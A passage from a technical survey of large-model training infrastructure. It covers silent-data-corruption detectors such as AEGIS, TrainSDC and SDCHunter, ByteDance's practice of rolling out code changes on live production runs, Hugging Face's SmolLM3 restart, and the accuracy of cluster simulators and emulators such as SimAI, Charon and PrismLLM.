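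Altenbernd and colleagues' single flips in exponent bits are therefore a harsh but atypical test. Scattering errors at random through an array isn't realistic either. Commercial simulators generally don't support delayed signals, so Tung and colleagues' simulation covers only points stuck at 0 or 1 and leaves out many of the faults that depend on heat or clock speed.

### Catching errors during training

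One way to check a matrix multiplication is with a checksum. If C = A × B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the result. The right side gets the same sums in a different way, with much less computation than repeating the multiplication. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a first row of (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a fault changes the 22 to 150, the sums no longer match.

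Rounding also makes the sums differ slightly, so Ma and colleagues ignored differences within a theoretical limit for rounding error. The checksums missed the faults on almost all of their nodes. The errors may have been too small or occurred outside matrix multiplication. Computing the checksums may also have made the faults appear less often.

AEGIS computes checksums before the GPU rounds values to 16 bits, which let it detect errors about 10,000 times smaller in tests with injected faults. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of each version, and any difference between the two reveals an error. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation during a pipeline bubble, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

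Comparing repeated work detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. AEGIS kept the training slowdown to 0.86%, partly by running the checksums on only a sample of operations. For 35 million GPU-hours of training, that slowdown adds about 300,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose the checks in *TrainSDC* based on which errors had lasting effects. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly tokens influence each other in attention, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Most other errors in the forward pass caused a bigger jump in the loss that soon faded. TrainSDC therefore computes queries and keys twice, and for the rest of the forward pass only checks for sudden changes in the size of the computed values.

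To protect the backward pass, TrainSDC multiplies the loss, and with it every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount, so a flip of bit 3 makes a value 256 times larger or smaller. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0 and a flip makes them grow. While the gradients are scaled up, more of their exponent bits are 1, so more of the flips shrink them, which does little harm.

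Xia and colleagues tested this on six A100 GPUs with models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. When they corrupted 100,000 values at a time, unprotected training failed, but protected training ended with almost the same loss as a run without faults. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller one.

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector checks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter update and repeats the step when it finds one. It slowed training by about 1% in their tests but by 11–12% in Xia and colleagues' tests, so a slowdown measured in one set-up may not apply to another.

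Both of these schemes assume that a repeated calculation will be correct. In the experiments it always was, because the researchers switched off the injection for the repeat. But Lei and colleagues traced every incident they found to a lasting fault in a GPU, and some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed every time. If a GPU produces the same wrong answer twice, comparing the two answers won't reveal the error.

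SDCHunter, Zheng and colleagues' system, compares different GPUs instead. It starts only when somebody notices a problem. It then divides the cluster into two halves that replay the same training data, and compares fingerprints of the data that passes between pipeline stages. This slows the replay by less than 4% and usually identifies a group of suspect machines in fewer than 100 steps. Engineers can then resume training without that group and look for the faulty GPU separately. SDCHunter had found 40 faulty GPUs by the time of the study.

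### Testing a detector

Engineers need to know how many faults a detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm. They can test it on real faulty chips, on injected faults, or against a second copy of the same computation.

| Detector | Faults in the test | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's offline diagnostics | 8 real faulty machines | 2 of 8 |
| AEGIS | The same 8 machines | 8 of 8 |
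| SDCHunter | Real GPUs with confirmed faults | 100% |
| SDCHunter | Injected faults | 91% |
| TrainSDC's check on the size of values | Injected, 10 wrong values at a time | 15–35% |
| TrainSDC's check on the size of values | Injected, 100,000 wrong values at a time | 67–85% |

Real faulty chips produce realistic errors, but few are available. A detector that finds 8 out of 8 faults could still, at 95% confidence, have a true detection rate of only 69%. The samples are also biased, because they contain only chips already identified as faulty and so exclude any that every existing test misses. The vendor's diagnostics, which can take more than eight hours to find a faulty GPU, did badly partly because all eight machines had passed offline tests before entering the cluster. Lei and colleagues cite a figure of about 70% for the same kind of test elsewhere. Ma and colleagues' nodes have the opposite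 bias, since they came from a group that had failed stress tests.

Lei and colleagues replayed jobs and investigated crashes in production to look for faults that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was outside the part of the model that AEGIS checks. AEGIS had caught 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs, but the researchers acknowledge that others may have gone undetected.

Engineers can inject as many faults as they want and measure the detection rate precisely. Injection also takes much less compute than waiting for natural errors. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that their 7,664 runs took about 11,500 hours. Even if all 16 GPUs were busy throughout, that is 184,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the GPU-hours expected per natural event at Meta's rate. But the detection rate applies only to the errors injected. On the smaller of Xia and colleagues' two models, TrainSDC's check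 found 15% of the faults when each corrupted 10 values and 67% when each corrupted 100,000. Nobody knows which of these fault sizes is closer to the mix of errors in a real cluster.

False alarms are easier to measure because they require only healthy hardware. Xia and colleagues saw one in 1,628 fault-free steps. If each alarm only repeats a six-second step, the delay hardly matters. But at Llama 3's pace, with one real event every nine days, there would be about 80 false alarms for each real event, too many to remove a node each time. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more common than real events would take about 390,000 steps without a false alarm. A small cluster can run these steps cheaply, though it may not produce every unusual value that occurs in a large job. In production, AEGIS issued 21 warnings about unusual values that it couldn't confirm as errors at the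 time. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce, six from one GPU whose suspected fault they couldn't reproduce, and three from the early phase of training, when values are less stable.

Engineers can measure both kinds of mistake by duplicating computation. If two GPUs should give identical results and don't, at least one is wrong, whatever the cause. An engineer can then check whether the detector raised an alarm for each mismatch, and whether it raised any without one. Ma and colleagues compared pairs of nodes this way and found that checksums were missing errors. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting errors by full duplication takes twice the normal computation. Duplicating enough training to see ten natural events would take another 35 million GPU-hours.

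Ma and colleagues suggest a version that uses fewer GPUs, in which one extra copy of the model repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 128 copies, this needs only 0.8% more GPUs and checks each copy once every 128 steps. At Llama 3's pace, it would catch a GPU that computes wrong answers at every step within 13 minutes. Catching one that does so in one step in 10,000 would take 1.28 million steps on average, or about three months.

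All these comparisons work only if healthy GPUs produce exactly the same numbers, and changes to the infrastructure can prevent that. Computers round after each addition, so adding gradients in a different order changes the last digits. Zheng and colleagues report that NCCL can change the order automatically when a network card fails. ByteDance therefore keeps NCCL's algorithms and number of channels constant. This changed the step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

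Fixing these settings doesn't help an engineer compare a new collective algorithm with the old one, because the two can give different numerical results even when both are correct. Running a smaller copy of the job doesn't help either. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, using 64 healthy GPUs instead of 128 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

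## How changes are tried on the production run itself

The only cluster big enough for a full-size test is usually busy training a model. Jia and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, report that production jobs occupy most GPUs and leave only tens or hundreds for development. Engineers can check a change on those GPUs, but its first test at full scale is often the training run itself.

### Why the training run becomes the test

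Many jobs used to share a large cluster, but Jiang and colleagues point out that training a single language model can now take all of it. A separate full-size test can then start only if the training run stops. Suppose ten engineers each need half an hour a day on 9,600 GPUs. Their tests would take five hours a day, or 21% of the cluster's time, and cost $96,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. If they test their changes in the training run instead, the GPUs keep training the model during the tests, as long as the changes are correct.

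Test results also go out of date. Jia and colleagues note that engineers keep rewriting kernels and that a new generation of GPUs arrives about every two years. After each change, engineers have to repeat their tests at scale.

Freezing the software for the length of a run isn't practical either, because different phases of training need different code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes up to five phases. The first is a warm-up with fewer copies of the model, which lets engineers check changes to the training algorithm before using the whole cluster. Later phases change the mix of data and lengthen the sequences, for example from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Long sequences need their own parallelism code, which may not run on the full cluster until late in training. When ByteDance first used such code in a production job, it caused several failures.

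Frequent restarts are normal. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 runs in ten days. Some runs ended because of a failure and others because engineers wanted to change something. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose over the ten days as the engineers retuned the parallelism scheme and combined kernels.

### How ByteDance releases a change

ByteRobust, the system that manages ByteDance's training jobs, recorded 778,135 jobs of all sizes and about 55,000 incidents over three months. Engineers caused 9,582 of these incidents (17.3%), more than 100 a day, by deliberately restarting a job to change its code or data.

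An engineer first checks a change on a few machines. If it fixes an urgent bug, ByteRobust stops training immediately to apply it. Otherwise, ByteRobust applies the change after the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If nothing fails within a set time, such as 24 hours, ByteRobust restarts the job to apply the change.

The job restarts in place, keeping its machines and their software environment and replacing only the code. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 GPUs, an in-place update took 65 seconds, while sending the whole job back to the scheduler took 768. At $2 per GPU-hour, that GPU time costs about $600 instead of $7,000. Because the machines stay the same, the update also can't bring in a new faulty one.

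Engineers sometimes then roll the job back several steps and rerun them with the new code. The old code already computed the loss for those steps, so engineers can check that the new values match bit for bit. Rerunning ten six-second steps on 9,600 GPUs uses 160 GPU-hours, which cost $320. If the job fails after an update and a restart doesn't help, ByteRobust restores the old code and training continues while engineers look for the bug.

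ByteDance reports on two training jobs that ran on 9,600 GPUs, one for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and one for a mixture-of-experts model.

| | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved by replacing machines | 143 | 80 |
| Restarts to change code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Rollbacks to older code | 12 | 14 |
| Final MFU relative to the first version | 1.25 times | 1.58 times |

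The mixture-of-experts job had more updates and rollbacks in one month than the dense job had in three. ByteDance says this is because mixture-of-experts models need custom kernels and communication code, whereas the standard software for dense models is already well tuned.

The dense job reached an ETTR of 97%. The remaining 3% of three months on 9,600 GPUs is about 620,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million, but updates account for very little of it. A restart for a code or data change took 57 seconds on average, so 20 restarts come to about 3,000 GPU-hours. A 1% speedup halfway through the job would have saved about 100,000 GPU-hours. Because restarts use so little compute, even a change with a modest chance of helping is worth trying on the production run.

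The MFU gains are weaker evidence that tuning needs a full-scale run. ByteDance started both jobs with what it calls a naive version of the code, and some of the later improvements might also have shown up on a smaller cluster. MFU can also change after an update for other reasons, such as a straggler being removed from the job in the same restart.

### New code or a bad machine

When a job fails soon after an update, engineers have to work out whether the new code or a machine caused the failure. ByteDance counted the root causes of three common symptoms over one month, in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs.

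| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| NaN values | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 47 |

"Infrastructure" here covers the hardware and the systems around the job, such as storage, and "user code" includes the training framework as well as the model. The symptom is some evidence of the cause, since most hangs came from infrastructure and most illegal memory accesses came from user code. But each symptom had both kinds of cause, and overall the two kinds were almost equally common.

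Timing becomes less informative as jobs grow. If unrelated failures arrive at a constant average rate, with a mean time M between them, the chance of at least one in the first t hours after a harmless update is

1 − e^(−t/M)

The table applies this to the first hour. It also shows how long a non-urgent change waits on average for the next failure, with a limit of 24 hours. For ByteDance's dense job, M comes from the 143 failures that ended with a machine being replaced. The other two values of M come from Meta.

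| Job | Time between failures | Average wait for a failure | Chance of an unrelated failure within an hour of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 15 hours | 12 hours | 6% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 28% |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 96% |

If a run on 9,600 GPUs crashes within an hour of an update, that is good reason to suspect the code, but on 100,000 GPUs a crash in that hour would almost certainly happen even without the update.

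Waiting for a failure before applying an update can make later problems harder to diagnose. If the failure also removes a machine, the job restarts with new code and a new machine at the same time, and either could be the cause of a new problem. ByteRobust reduces this risk by keeping ready a few spare machines that have already passed a self-check, though such checks don't catch every fault.

ByteRobust restarts failed jobs without first trying to settle the cause. If its monitoring points clearly to one machine, it replaces that machine. If an error message points to a line of code, it rolls the code back. If the evidence is less clear, it runs hardware tests. If those pass, it restarts the job unchanged in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, it rolls the code back, and if that fails too, it searches for a hidden hardware fault. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust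 resolved 32.5% of failures by replacing machines after real-time checks, 22.7% by restarting the job unchanged, 9.2% by rolling the code back and 1.2% by the final search.

This order gets training going again quickly, but a successful rollback is not proof that the code was at fault. Suppose code and hardware are equally likely causes, that a rollback always cures a code bug, and that a hardware fault would return during the next few hours with probability r. If the job then runs without trouble, the probability that the code was to blame is

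1 / (2 − r)

This is 91% for a hardware fault that returns 90% of the time, so the rollback is fairly good evidence. It is 59% for a fault that returns 30% of the time. It would be 51%, hardly better than a coin toss, for the GPU that Lei and colleagues describe, which gave a different result in one training run out of 50. The engineers might then spend days looking for a bug in correct code while the faulty GPU stays in the job. Putting the new code back and seeing the same failure again would be much better evidence, but it means deliberately risking another interruption.

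### Finding the machine when the code is innocent

The final search replays the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines and runs a shortened model on each. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, one of those four is faulty. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups.

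The replay keeps the tensor and pipeline parallelism of the real job and reduces only the number of model copies and layers. ByteDance chose this because general stress tests change the pattern of computation and communication, which may make the fault disappear. The method still needs the fault to appear in both rounds. This happens 81% of the time for a fault that appears in 90% of replays, but only 9% of the time for one that appears in 30%.

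Silent faults can therefore take a long time to find. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to identify GPUs that made errors only with a certain number format. If a 9,600-GPU job had to wait that long, it would lose at least 76,800 GPU-hours, or about $154,000. ByteRobust averaged 71 minutes to resolve a NaN value, compared with 93 seconds for a CUDA error, a common GPU software or hardware error with a clear message.

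To avoid such waits, ByteRobust often removes more machines than necessary. When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what every process is doing and looks for the group that differs from the rest. In one case it removed a pipeline of six machines and restarted the job with spares. Background stress tests took several days to show that two of the six had defective GPU cores. In a 9,600-GPU job, removing a whole pipeline usually takes out eight machines, of which six or seven are healthy. ByteDance accepts this because eight machines are less than 1% of the cluster.

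The tests themselves can also cause trouble. ByteDance once traced a drop in MFU to a diagnostic program that had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed. The GPUs slowed down, although neither the training code nor the hardware was faulty.

### When a bit-for-bit comparison works

A comparison with a known-good run can separate a real bug from ordinary numerical noise. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at ByteDance do this. They start the suspect version and an older version from the same checkpoint with the same random seed. The OpGuard software records a short fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each main operation and reports the first place where the two runs differ.

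Two correct runs produce identical results only if they add numbers in the same order, so OpGuard fixes the order of the training data, the choice of kernels, and the algorithm and network layout of each collective. Many changes then leave the results identical, though new all-reduce algorithms do not. Zhou and colleagues matched runs several code versions apart, runs with and without recomputed activations, and even runs from different training frameworks.

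Engineers could instead accept small differences, but then small bugs are easy to miss. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls on ordering and ignored differences below 0.001, the method pinpointed only 7 of 20 production bugs.

Repeating a few steps after an update also misses bugs that only rare data triggers. In one run on about 1,000 GPUs, a gradient-size alert appeared only after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without finding the cause, a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few numbers in the table that converts tokens into vectors, but only when the data contained unusual combinations of tokens. The first visible change in the loss was 0.00001, on a loss of more than 4. The faulty kernel was part of PyTorch and had contained the bug for seven years, so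 a rollback to ByteDance's previous code might not have removed it.

With OpGuard, this diagnosis took about 15 minutes. Engineers had needed between four hours and 14 days to diagnose each of 11 well-documented bugs, and with OpGuard this took 5 to 30 minutes. The OpGuard times cover only reading and confirming the result, not the replays, so the comparison somewhat overstates the time saved. Replays with OpGuard take 1.25 to 1.94 times as long as normal training, depending on how many operations it checks.

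A smaller replay saves GPU time but can miss the fault. One failure on 1,024 machines didn't recur when engineers replayed the job on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. A lighter version of OpGuard can run during production and slows training by about 1%. It found 21 machines that corrupted data, all of which had passed the manufacturer's health checks.

### A bug found after a trillion tokens

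A rollback restores the old code but doesn't repair a model that has already trained with a bug. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a case. The company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs and 11 trillion tokens. It ran more than 100 ablations during the project, which are small experiments that each change one thing. Before the launch, each ablation of the full-size model used 100 billion tokens.

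Throughput collapsed within hours of the launch. The full dataset was 24 terabytes, far more than the ablations had used, and the shared storage system kept moving parts of it to slower storage. Engineers copied the data to every node's own disks, but throughput kept dropping sharply.

The team suspected the hardware until they reproduced the drops on any single node they chose. The cause was the dataloader, the component that feeds training examples to the GPUs. It built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the full run had 3.2 million steps instead of 32,000. A single-node test with the production step count would have been enough to find this bug before the launch.

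Hugging Face restored the speed by switching to a dataloader from an earlier project, but this dataloader read long documents in order. A single poor-quality file could then fill a whole batch, and the loss became noisier. The team reshuffled the data and launched again.

This time training ran smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, however, evaluations showed the model performing worse than SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters, had at the same stage, although the loss curve looked normal. The engineers had already tested every change to the model and data, so they examined the largest remaining difference, SmolLM3's use of 2-way tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not used.

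Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it was clearly worse. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and the software had given both tensor-parallel ranks the same random seed. The two halves of each divided layer therefore started with related values instead of independent ones. The team found the fix, a few lines of code, within a day of noticing the problem. But no later update could undo the bad start, so they threw away the first trillion tokens of training and began again.

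| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 115,200 | $230,400 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | $92,160 |
| Main training run | 276,480 | $552,960 |

The restart and debugging used a sixth as much GPU time as the main run. Hugging Face expected that without the restart, its model would be about as good as SmolLM2 but cost almost twice as much to train.

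The full run exposed the bug. The ablations had missed it because every ablation of the 3-billion-parameter model used tensor parallelism. Both versions in each comparison had the same fault, so the differences between them still made sense. More ablations of the same kind, or more GPUs, wouldn't have helped. A small test with and without tensor parallelism might have exposed the bug if somebody had thought of it, and it needn't have been expensive. Hugging Face's standard ablation trains a 1-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on eight GPUs, so two of them use 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150.

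### Rare bugs in a very large run

Some bugs are much harder to catch in advance, even with large tests. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes by Glenn Lockwood, quotes OpenAI staff on training that model. OpenAI did several very large trial runs before the launch and built systems to distinguish hardware faults from data corruption, machine-learning bugs and race conditions. The real run still crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, which one speaker called "very easy to dismiss".

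According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the same discussion, the team voted on the likely cause of a group of problems, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in PyTorch's function for adding numbers, in a part of the code that most users never reach. Fixing it removed several symptoms that had seemed unrelated.

As with rare slowdowns, a small test would probably miss such a crash. If the crash occurs once in 1,000 steps at full scale and the risk is the same for every GPU, an engineer testing on 1% of the cluster would need about 300,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it. At six seconds a step, that would take about three weeks.

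## Testing without the full cluster: simulators and emulators

When the full cluster is busy or too expensive, engineers can imitate it. A simulator predicts how a job would run from a model of the hardware and software. An emulator runs the real software for some ranks and imitates the rest of the cluster. Both keep the job at its production size, whereas a downscaled test changes the job in ways that can mislead. But every such tool omits something, and engineers can't use it to find problems in what it omits.

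### How a simulator computes a step time

Dong and colleagues divide a training simulator's work into five stages. The simulator splits the model according to the recipe, assigns the pieces to accelerators, builds a graph of operations, estimates how long each operation takes, and combines the estimates into a step time.

Each node in the graph is a computation or a data transfer, and each link means one operation must wait for another. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud simulator that gets this graph from the training software. The simulator starts the real software on a single server with settings for the full cluster and skips all communication. The software then lists the computations and collectives it would have carried out. SimAI adds the links between them, which its developers checked against profiles from a 1,024-GPU cluster. *Charon* (2026) presents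 a ByteDance simulator that instead reads the model's PyTorch code and inserts the collectives each parallelism scheme requires.

The most accurate way to estimate a computation's duration is to time it on a real GPU. Both simulators keep databases of such measurements. If there is no measurement, they can use the roofline model:

time = the larger of (arithmetic operations / arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

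Suppose a kernel needs 2 trillion arithmetic operations and moves 1 GB of data, on a chip that performs 500 trillion operations and moves 2 TB per second. The arithmetic takes 4 ms and the data movement takes 0.5 ms, so the roofline estimate is the longer time, 4 ms. Roofline estimates are less accurate for complicated kernels. In Charon's tests, the estimate for FlashAttention-3, an optimized attention kernel, was off by 32% on average, while a statistical model trained on measured kernels was off by 2%.

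A simulator can model communication with a formula, like the one for the ring all-reduce, or by following individual packets through the network. SimAI follows packets. It uses a modified copy of NCCL to find out which algorithm NCCL would choose, then breaks each collective into messages between pairs of GPUs. Simulating this much detail is slow, and an early version took more than 24 hours to simulate one step of GPT-3 on 128 GPUs. Real GPUs finish that step in two seconds, which costs about 14 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. The developers later made SimAI 23 times faster, which would cut the simulation to about an hour.

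Once every operation has a duration, the simulator calculates when each one starts. An operation starts as soon as its GPU is free and everything it depends on has finished. The table shows a pipeline with two stages and two micro-batches, where a forward pass takes 10 ms, a backward pass 20 ms and a transfer between stages 1 ms.

| Operation | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, micro-batch 1 | 0–10 ms | 11–21 ms |
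| Backward pass, micro-batch 1 | 42–62 ms | 21–41 ms |
| Forward pass, micro-batch 2 | 10–20 ms | 41–51 ms |
| Backward pass, micro-batch 2 | 72–92 ms | 51–71 ms |

These operations take 92 ms, although each stage works for only 60 ms. The pipeline bubble accounts for 30 ms of the difference, as Meta's formula predicts, and transfers for the other 2 ms. A simulator that left out the links between the stages would report 60 ms, 35% too low.

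Computation and communication slow each other down when they run at the same time on one GPU. Charon accounts for this by multiplying the duration of the overlapping parts by slowdown factors measured on real hardware.

Simulators are most useful when the hardware doesn't exist yet and so can't be tested. Alibaba used SimAI to decide how much network bandwidth to give each H100. In a simulation of 1,024 GPUs, going from 200 to 400 gigabits per second improved performance by 19%, and Alibaba chose the faster network. For the H20, a GPU with less computing power, the same upgrade improved performance by only 6%, so Alibaba chose 200. *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (2026) describes a platform with a similar role in Meta's network design.

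### How accurate simulators are

The error of a simulator depends heavily on the job.

| Simulator | Job | Accelerators | Error in step time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAI | Dense models, 13–175 billion parameters | Up to 1,024 | 1.9% on average | Its developers |
| SimAI | Mixture-of-experts model, 235 billion | Several cluster sizes | 77.2% on average | PrismLLM's developers |
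| Charon | Large ByteDance training jobs | Up to nearly 10,000 | Under 3.74% | Its developers |
| Phantora | Dense model, 4 billion | 32 | 12–64% | PrismLLM's developers |
| vTrain | Dense model, 1.8 billion | 8 | 1.86% on average | LM-SimBench's developers |
| Calculon | Dense model, 1.8 billion | 8 | 8.88% on average | LM-SimBench's developers |
| Calculon | Dense model, 32 billion | 32 | 34.3% | LM-SimBench's developers |

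The two results for SimAI come from different kinds of model, so they don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues tested it on variants of GPT-3 and LLaMA, which made up more than 94% of the language models in their survey of recent jobs. Jia and colleagues tested it on a mixture-of-experts model. They were presenting a competing tool, PrismLLM, but two of them had also worked on SimAI.

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the 77.2% error. SimAI's description of the job doesn't capture how pipeline stages wait for each other, so it leaves out the pipeline bubble. It also omits steps specific to mixture-of-experts models, such as choosing experts, rearranging tokens and combining the results.

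The bubble can explain only part of the error. The job had four pipeline stages and eight micro-batches, so by Meta's formula the bubble equals 3/8 of the useful work. Leaving it out would make the estimate about 27% too low. SimAI also came within 4% on GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which its benchmark suite runs with eight pipeline stages. If SimAI's estimates were too low, as both explanations imply, the missing expert operations look like the bigger problem.

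Keeping a simulator up to date takes a lot of work. SimAI's developers first tried to rebuild the logic of two training frameworks by hand. Understanding each one could take months, and the frameworks kept changing, so they switched to running the real software. Even now they have to adapt SimAI to each new version of NCCL.

Charon's results suggest that mixture-of-experts models aren't inherently hard to simulate. The tests covered dense models and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and the large-scale ones included expert parallelism. The error never exceeded 5.35%. The comparison with real runs on nearly 10,000 GPUs is the best evidence in the table that a simulator can work at production scale.

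A simulator's estimate of total time can be accurate even when its estimates for individual operations have larger errors. In one of Charon's tests, the simulator estimated 12.98 ms for the backward pass's reduce-scatter, which took 14.5 ms. An engineer trying to speed up that collective would start from an estimate about 10% too low. Charon also leaves out random variation in network speed and changing congestion, so it can't show how they would affect a new recipe.

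Phantora runs the real training program but replaces the software that controls the GPUs and their communication with imitations. Jia and colleagues found a typical error of 12%, which rose to 64% as they shortened the sequences. They blame its simplified model of collectives and its omission of the time the CPU spends running Python code. For example, if a step takes 1 second of GPU work plus 0.14 seconds of CPU delay, a simulator that omits the delay has an error of 12%. If shorter sequences reduce the GPU work to 0.08 seconds and the delay stays the same, the error is 64%. A simulator that is accurate when GPUs are busy may therefore be inaccurate for small workloads.

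### What the LM-SimBench measurements show

Published error rates are hard to compare because each team tests its simulator on different models and hardware. Dong and colleagues built LM-SimBench to give different simulators the same test. It contains measurements of 348 configurations on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, covering 23 combinations of model and sequence length.

The dataset contains 348 configurations, but Dong and colleagues compared only two simulators, on six configurations of one small model. The average error was 8.88% for Calculon, which uses formulas, and 1.86% for vTrain, which uses measured operation times. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration and the top three. Calculon took 1.8 ms per configuration and vTrain took 25 ms, so either could check a thousand configurations in under half a minute.

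vTrain's accuracy depended on which measurements it started from. With ten configurations that varied data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, its error on a fixed test set was 2.08%. With six that covered only the extremes of tensor parallelism, the error was 11.77%. A team that wants to simulate many kinds of recipe therefore has to run a varied set of real tests first.

vTrain also did badly on one part of the step, the communication time that doesn't overlap with computation. The average error was 136% on a scale that divides the difference by the mean of the predicted and measured values. A prediction about five times too high would give that figure. vTrain treated communication as if it ran one operation at a time, while the real job overlapped much of it. vTrain would therefore be a poor guide to a change that improves this overlap, even though its total step times were good.

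Calculon's memory model rejected 7 of 20 configurations that did fit, in several cases because it overestimated memory use by 13–29 GiB. An engineer who relied on it could miss the best configuration without seeing its predicted speed. Calculon's 34.3% error on the larger model came partly from underestimating matrix multiplications, although it also had to use a different type of attention because it didn't support the model's own.

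Measurements on one kind of chip can also narrow the choice of configurations for another. Dong and colleagues ran two small models on eight Ascend chips and on eight NVIDIA V100s. For both models, the three fastest configurations on the Ascend chips included the fastest on the V100s. Using only the fastest Ascend configuration would have made one model 6.9% slower than necessary on the V100s, so it was safer to shortlist a few configurations and test them there.

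### Simulators checked on 32 GPUs and used for 1,024

Some researchers check a simulator on a small cluster and then use it to model a much larger one. *LiveR* (2026), which presents a system for reconfiguring a training job while it runs, uses 32 real GPUs and simulates up to 1,024. At 32 GPUs, the simulator's predictions were within 5% of the measurements, which the paper says gives confidence in the larger results. *R2CC* also uses 32 real GPUs and simulates 1,024.

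A match at 32 GPUs mainly shows that the simulator gets the computation times and the bandwidth right. It is much weaker evidence about costs that grow with the number of ranks. Suppose the true delay per message in a ring all-reduce is 10 µs but the simulator uses 5 µs. The table uses the same 1 GB of data and 50 GB/s bandwidth as the earlier example.

| Ranks | True time | Simulated time | Error |
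|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 39.4 ms | 39.1 ms | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 60.4 ms | 50.2 ms | 17% |
| 16,384 | 367.7 ms | 203.8 ms | 45% |

The simulator would easily pass a 5% check on 32 GPUs and still be badly wrong on 1,024. Start-up work that grows with the square of the number of ranks is even easier to miss, because it is about a thousand times smaller on 32 ranks than on 1,024.

A better check is to calibrate the simulator on smaller clusters and compare its predictions with measurements from the largest one available. *LiveR* could have calibrated its simulator on 8 and 16 GPUs and predicted the results for 32. This would test whether the simulator gets the trend right, but not whether the trend continues to 1,024. It also wouldn't reveal a limit that only a larger job reaches, such as a full queue in the operating system. The simulated results for *LiveR* and *R2CC* show what would happen if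 nothing new appeared between 32 and 1,024 GPUs.

### How PrismLLM runs a few ranks for real

An engineer usually needs to watch only a few ranks at a time, so PrismLLM, the emulator that Jia and colleagues developed, runs those ranks with the real training program on real GPUs. Other GPUs, called assistants, send them the messages that the missing ranks would have sent. PrismLLM therefore needs data on what every rank sends and when, and collecting it would seem to require a full-size run.

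PrismLLM starts by recording the ranks a few at a time. Suppose a job has 256 ranks but the engineer has only four GPUs. Four ranks run until they reach a collective that needs ranks that aren't running. PrismLLM then saves their state in the node's main memory and runs four others. When all the members of the collective have reached it, PrismLLM carries it out on the CPU, and those ranks can continue. Repeating this for every rank produces a complete graph of the job's computations and data exchanges. The graph doesn't have useful timings yet, because the swapping distorts them.

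Swapping is slow because saving and restoring the memory of a nearly full 80 GB GPU can take more than two minutes. Recording a 2,048-GPU job this way took about nine hours on 32 GPUs. Jia and colleagues found two ways to shorten this. First, most of the numbers that ranks exchange don't affect which operations run next, so PrismLLM can use made-up values and let each rank run without waiting for the others. Only the dataloader status, the token numbers and the amounts of data sent to each expert needed special handling in their jobs. This cut the recording time to 64 minutes. Second, the job had 64 copies of the model doing identical work, so PrismLLM could record one copy of 32 ranks and relabel the recording for the others, which took about a minute.

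PrismLLM then measures the timings in slices, and again it needs to cover only one copy of the model. In a job with 1,024 ranks, ranks 0 to 7 run for real on one node while assistant GPUs stand in for the ranks they communicate with. Ranks 8 to 15 run next, and so on. Because these ranks run at normal speed, the measurements include effects that are hard to model, such as computation and communication competing for the same GPU.

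The slices ran at different times, so PrismLLM has to align them. A rank can't receive data before another rank has sent it, and a collective can't finish before its last member arrives. PrismLLM shifts the recorded timings until they satisfy these rules, much as a simulator does. In one test, skipping this alignment reduced the estimated step time from 5.7 to 5.13 seconds.

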